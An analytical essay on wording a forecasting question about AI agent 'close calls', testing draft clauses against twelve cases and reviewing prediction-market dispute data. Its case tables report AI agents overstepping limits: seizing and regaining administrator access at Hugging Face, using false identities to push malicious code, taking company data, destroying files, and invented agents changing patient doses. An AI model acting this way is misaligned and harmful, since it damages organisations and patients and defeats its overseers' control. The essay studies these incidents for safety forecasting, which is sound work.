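Clause 8 allows nine months for late disclosures, slightly longer than Anthropic took to find and disclose its January 2026 incident. Clause 9 avoids counting agents because early counts can be badly wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were involved.

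### Twelve cases

The table applies the draft question to nine real cases, treating them as if they fell within the question's dates, and to three invented ones. In the hospital cases, the agent noted that it had no permission to change doses, and the pharmacist was the only remaining check. In the valve case, the agent saw no clear sign that the plant was real, and no alarm or member of staff would have stopped the explosion.

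| Case | Highest question it meets | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Boundary breach | Severity |
| Mythos 5 uses false identities to push malicious code into a public project | Boundary breach, possibly close call | Severity |
| Opus 4.7 takes data from a real company | Boundary breach | Severity |
| Anthropic's research model breaks into a system, then stops | None, but arguable | Knowledge |
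| OpenAI's model posts its work on GitHub against instructions | Boundary breach | Severity |
| A coding agent attacks a volunteer in a blog post | None, because nobody has identified the operator | Request |
| Google's coding agent destroys a user's files | None | Boundary |
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude | None | Request |
| Mythos 5 attacks an invented person in a simulated exercise | None | Request |
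| Invented: an agent changes forty patients' doses and a pharmacist notices | Close call | Barriers |
| Invented: the pharmacist is away and a patient dies | Harmful incident | Severity |
| Invented: an agent sends a command to a locked valve, believing the plant is simulated | None | Knowledge |

Most of these verdicts seem reasonable. The blog-post case is frustrating, because the agent may well have acted on its own. But while its operator is unknown, nobody can rule out that they asked for the post. Resolving Yes on a guess would also encourage people to stage such events anonymously.

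The first two rows show more serious problems with the draft. It puts hundreds of agents that seized administrator access at another company in the same category as one model that posted its work in the wrong place. The resolver would also have to guess whether the malicious code would have done $100 million of damage if the project's maintainer had accepted it.

Both problems come from the severity clause, and they resemble the one that Gomez and colleagues had with distress. The clause has no good way to measure the harm in these cases. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable proxies before incidents happen, for thresholds that are hard to apply in practice. The revised clause 5 does this by adding two more kinds of severe harm:

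> An agent keeps unauthorised administrator access to an organisation's systems for at least 30 days, or code it planted runs on at least 1,000 computers without their owners' consent.

The Hugging Face intrusion now probably counts as a close call because of what the agents did inside OpenAI. They had repeatedly regained access there, and the only working barrier was an alarm that staff were slow to respond to. Even if the tests had ended before the 30 days were up, the access might have continued, because later agents had already picked up keys that earlier ones left behind.

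The case of the false identities also becomes easier to settle. The maintainer's review was a single barrier, so the main question is how many computers would have run the code. The council can estimate that from the number of people who install the project's updates. The GitHub post is still correctly classified as only a boundary breach.

After the revision, somebody who cares only about deaths will learn less from a Yes, because an agent could keep access for a month and do nothing with it. The announcement of the result should therefore state which kind of severe harm the event caused or nearly caused.

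### What happens if the clauses change

Three other changes would affect six of the twelve verdicts. The next table shows the revised draft with one change made at a time.

| Case | Revised draft | Knowledge clause dropped | Events that began in tests excluded | Staged and simulated acts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably close call | Same | None | Same |
| False identities | Boundary breach or close call | Same | None | Same |
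| Opus 4.7 takes data | Boundary breach | Same | None | Same |
| Research model stops itself | None | Boundary breach | None | None |
| Locked valve | None | Close call | None | None |
| Simulated exercise | None | None | None | Boundary breach |

Without the knowledge clause, the draft question would cover dangerous agents in general, not only misaligned ones. A plant manager or an insurer may prefer that version, since an explosion does the same damage whether or not the agent knew the plant was real. The clause should stay if the question is meant to track misalignment.

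Asking both versions would be better still, because the difference between the two forecasts is the probability of a year in which the only close calls are honest mistakes. If forecasters gave 40% to a close call without the clause and 25% with it, that probability would be 15%.

If the question instead required an intention to harm, none of the twelve cases would resolve it Yes. Even the patient's death would not count, because the agent in that case was acting only to save stock. The question would cover the most frightening possibility, but it would probably resolve No year after year while agents did serious damage for other reasons.

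Excluding everything that began in a test removes the three most serious real cases in the table, but counting staged and simulated acts makes the boundary-breach question almost worthless, because researchers could make it resolve Yes whenever they wanted.

### How often questions end in dispute

Most forecasting questions resolve without trouble. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, someone proposes an answer and others can challenge it. If they keep disagreeing, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the result. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) found that traders had challenged the answers to 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 Polymarket questions with usable records.

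Other counts are a little higher or less exact. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) identifies 2,358 disputed questions, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. The counts cover different periods and use different units, and Mahrous's sample contains many short, repeated questions, such as those about a cryptocurrency's price over 15 minutes.

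The average dispute rate is a poor guide to a question about close calls. In Mahrous's data, the rate was 0.08% when an automatic price feed on a blockchain settled the question, 0.66% when traders had only the written description, and 1.01% when Mahrous could not identify a source. Disputed questions also had more money at stake on average, making up 0.31% of questions but 8.6% of the money traded.

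Even a question about a simple transaction can be disputed. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a market on whether a company sold any bitcoin by 31 May. Traders twice challenged a proposed resolution of "No", which sent the question to a vote. It is much harder to agree on whether an agent ignored clear signs that it was breaking a rule than on whether a company sold something.

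An annulled question never gets an answer, unlike most disputed ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They estimated a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own AI system. The range around that estimate is wide, roughly 1% to 8%, because a person checked only 100 of the questions, three of which needed annulling. All three depended on data that turned out to be unavailable, which is also a likely problem for a question about AI agents whose logs belong to their operators.

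Longer and more careful wording doesn't reliably prevent disputes. In Mahrous's data, each extra school grade of reading difficulty went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. If that held over five grades, the odds would nearly triple. Questions with a clause about unusual outcomes had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those questions, the ones covering more outcomes had fewer disputes. Mahrous suggests that question writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. This would explain both results, though the data can't establish what caused the disputes.

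Predicting which particular questions will cause trouble is harder. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked four AI models to judge from each question's rules whether it was disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mahrous's statistical model was better at ranking questions by risk, but a reviewer who checked the 5% it ranked riskiest would still have found only about 27% of the disputes. A question writer can't rely on a person or an AI reading the draft to catch every problem.

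### Strict rules or a judge

Strict rules can produce answers that don't reflect what a question was meant to measure. A forecasting tournament once included a question about a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea. The question was meant to be about military aggression, but the event that decided it was a Chinese fisherman stabbing a South Korean coast guard officer.

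Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes two newer examples. The prediction market Kalshi had promised to settle a question about the Oscars' audience when a major news source published a figure. The New York Times published one within minutes and a higher, corrected one the next day, but Kalshi kept to the first figure. On Polymarket, a question about whether the United States would invade Venezuela resolved No even though American forces had bombed the country and captured its president, because the rules required an attempt to control territory.

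Giving a sensible person the power to overrule such results does not always prevent them. Kalshi lets a staff member decide whether an event meets its criteria, and it still produced the Oscars answer. Discretion also makes forecasters predict the judge's decision as well as the event. Traders put more than $200 million into a question about whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit by a certain date in 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket that was hard to match to the rules, so the result depended on what UMA's voters would call a suit.

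Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear close call next year, and a further 20% chance that only a borderline one happens. The right forecast is 46% if the judge would accept 80% of borderline cases, and 34% if the judge would accept only 20% of them. This 12-point difference comes entirely from how the judge treats borderline cases, not from what AI agents do.

Judges may also have a stake in the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some of the UMA holders ruling on disputes had bet on the disputed questions.

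Neither strict rules nor judgement works well alone for defining a close call. The draft therefore uses strict rules for things people can look up or count, such as dates, sources, deaths and computers. It leaves room for judgement mainly in the boundary, knowledge and barriers clauses, where a stricter rule would be easier to apply but would often give the wrong answer. For example, counting only violations of a written ban would exclude the agent that invented people to deceive a maintainer, because nobody had specifically told it not to.

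### Settling what the wording can't

An ordinary administrator doesn't have time to make those judgements. The expert whom Bosse and colleagues hired took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed six days at OpenAI.

A resolution council is the obvious solution. Metaculus reserves its councils for questions that might be among the top 1% by impact, and can replace a member who becomes unavailable. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, also makes vague questions answerable this way, and many of its entries ask for a council's best estimate. The list marks a question about AI models sending out unauthorised copies of themselves as possibly unresolvable or too difficult, so people recognised this problem well before 2026.

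A council of five would probably be enough for the draft question. It should include somebody who has investigated accidents in another industry and somebody who can read an agent's logs. Members shouldn't bet on the question or have a financial interest in a company whose agent is involved. They should vote on each disputed clause separately before they discuss it, then publish their reasons. Separate votes make it harder for a member to decide that an event counts because it feels frightening, and then look for clauses to support that decision.

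AI models could help the council, but they shouldn't replace it yet. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed questions that UMA's process had settled, and the best model agreed with the final answer on about 90% of them. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each ruling, but models with web access may not always have followed this instruction. Agreement with UMA also doesn't mean the answer was right.

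Bosse and colleagues' AI resolver was wrong on four of the 100 questions that a person checked. It should have annulled three of the questions but annulled only one, which accounts for two of the four errors. A system that tends to give an answer when none is available would be poorly suited to resolving questions about incidents with missing logs. The council should also avoid using a model from the company under investigation.

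Published examples would help forecasters more than extra clauses would. Before the question opens, each council member could rate the twelve cases independently, and the platform could publish the ratings. If four members call the Hugging Face intrusion a close call and one does not, forecasters will know roughly how this council treats borderline cases and will no longer have to guess between the 46% and the 34%. If the council splits three to two on half of the cases, the author should rewrite the draft before anybody forecasts on it.

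It is best to do this early. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications to Polymarket questions, and most came after the question was set up but before anyone had proposed an answer. Metaculus is wary of clarifying open questions because people who relied on the old wording can lose points when the meaning changes. It is more willing when a question has only recently opened.

Some events will still divide the council, and resolving the question at a probability may then be fairer than choosing Yes or No. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving partial outcomes this way, at 75% Yes for example, rather than cancelling the question. The probability could be the share of council members who vote Yes, so a four-to-one vote for Yes would resolve the question at 80%.

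Graded answers make the forecasts harder to read. A forecast of 50% could mean that a clear close call is as likely as not, or that everyone expects an event on which the council will split evenly. Metaculus also doesn't allow partial answers to yes-or-no questions. Forecasters there could instead answer a numerical question, giving a probability for each possible number of Yes votes from the five members. That would distinguish a likely split from uncertainty about whether anything will happen.

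The draft close-call question resolves No if companies disclose nothing, even though silence is only weak evidence of safety. If the question were annulled instead, it could only resolve Yes or go unscored, and every forecaster would do best to answer 99%. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve No for this reason. Forecasts on the draft question are therefore about publicly documented events and will understate the true risk.

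The council can keep Metaculus's distinction between Ambiguous and annulled questions. For example, a question could resolve as Ambiguous if accounts conflict over whether an agent's instructions prohibited the act. If a source disappears, that alone doesn't justify either resolution, because Metaculus normally looks for an equivalent source and the draft accepts several kinds.

The question needs a rule for evidence that emerges after it resolves. Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. But if a company reveals in 2029 that its agent nearly killed somebody in 2027, the original No was correct under clause 8 and should stand, because forecasters were predicting what would be public by September 2028. The council should still publish a correction to the historical record, since anyone using the No to estimate how often close calls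 happen would otherwise leave this one out.
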